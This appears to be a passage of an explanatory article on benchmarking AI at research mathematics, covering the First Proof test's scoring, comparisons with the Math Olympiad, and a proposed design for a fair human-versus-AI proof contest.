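The C– grade appears only in Scientific American's headline, and the article doesn't explain it. On a common American scale, a C– corresponds to 70%, or seven out of ten. ProofCouncil's official score of six would be a D–, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five would be a failing grade.

A school grade makes sense when the teacher knows roughly how hard the exam is. The questions cover material the class has studied, some are easy, and earlier classes' results provide a standard. First Proof had no such standard, and its screening removed the easy questions. If it had added ten lemmas that the models could already prove, ProofCouncil would have scored 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its grade would have risen from D– to B– without any improvement in its mathematics.

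How hard a problem is for people doesn't help much in setting a scale for AI. Gilbert mentions a professor, possibly hypothetical, who considered his problem "a two-hint homework problem" that no AI could solve, and she asks what that means.

An average grade of C– also hides how much ChatGPT's ten answers varied. They included two essentially flawless proofs and one that depended on an invented theorem, and someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know about both.

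### What a fair contest would need

The International Mathematical Olympiad is closer to a real contest between people and machines, because students and AI models attempt the same problems for a fixed number of points. In 2025 OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports that five students had perfect scores. Those scores support the headline, but only about 10% of the contestants won gold, so most did worse than the AI.

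Time limits matter in the Olympiad too. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* points out that Google's system needed two to three days of computation in 2024, far beyond the 4.5-hour limit. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* says that by July 2026 two Chinese companies were reporting perfect scores on that year's problems. These problems are for school students, however, and even on them, grading humans and AI fairly takes some care. In 2025, for example, three former medallists, rather than the contest's official graders, marked OpenAI's answers.

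In a similar contest for research mathematics, the human entrants would be outside specialists who had never seen the problem, so its author couldn't take part. Having several specialists attempt each problem would show whether AI can match an expert in the field. Having the same few mathematicians attempt all ten would show whether AI can match a single mathematician across fields, which is probably much easier. The organizers would also have to choose the problems without first removing the ones that AI could solve.

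Humans and AI should have the same deadline and the same access to the literature. Even then, 24 hours is not the same for a person who has to sleep as for a program that works on ten problems at once. It would help to record who had a proof after an hour, a day and a week.

The organizers could also give the human experts and the AI systems the same budget. ProofCouncil cost about $350 for each of the nine problems it answered, which would pay for three and a half hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. ChatGPT cost $12 per problem, which would pay for seven minutes.

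Referees would then grade the human and AI answers together, in the same format, without knowing which were which. They might often guess correctly, because AI proofs tend to have an odd style, so the organizers could ask for their guesses and publish how often they were right. Both sides or neither should be allowed to revise their proofs after a first review.

Recruiting enough people would be difficult, because three human entrants per problem would require another 30 specialists from the same fields as the referees. Ten problems might still be too few to show whether humans outperform AI. If the specialists solved nine, including all six that ProofCouncil solved, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25.

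An easier first step would be to have the referees spend a day trying to solve their problem before they see any solutions. First Proof already has to recruit these outside experts. The closest the June test came to this was one referee's guess at how long P1 would take an expert. Nobody timed an expert, and a problem usually looks easier once you have read the solution. First Proof's announced plans for January 2027 include separate tests of open-weight and closed AI systems but don't mention human entrants.
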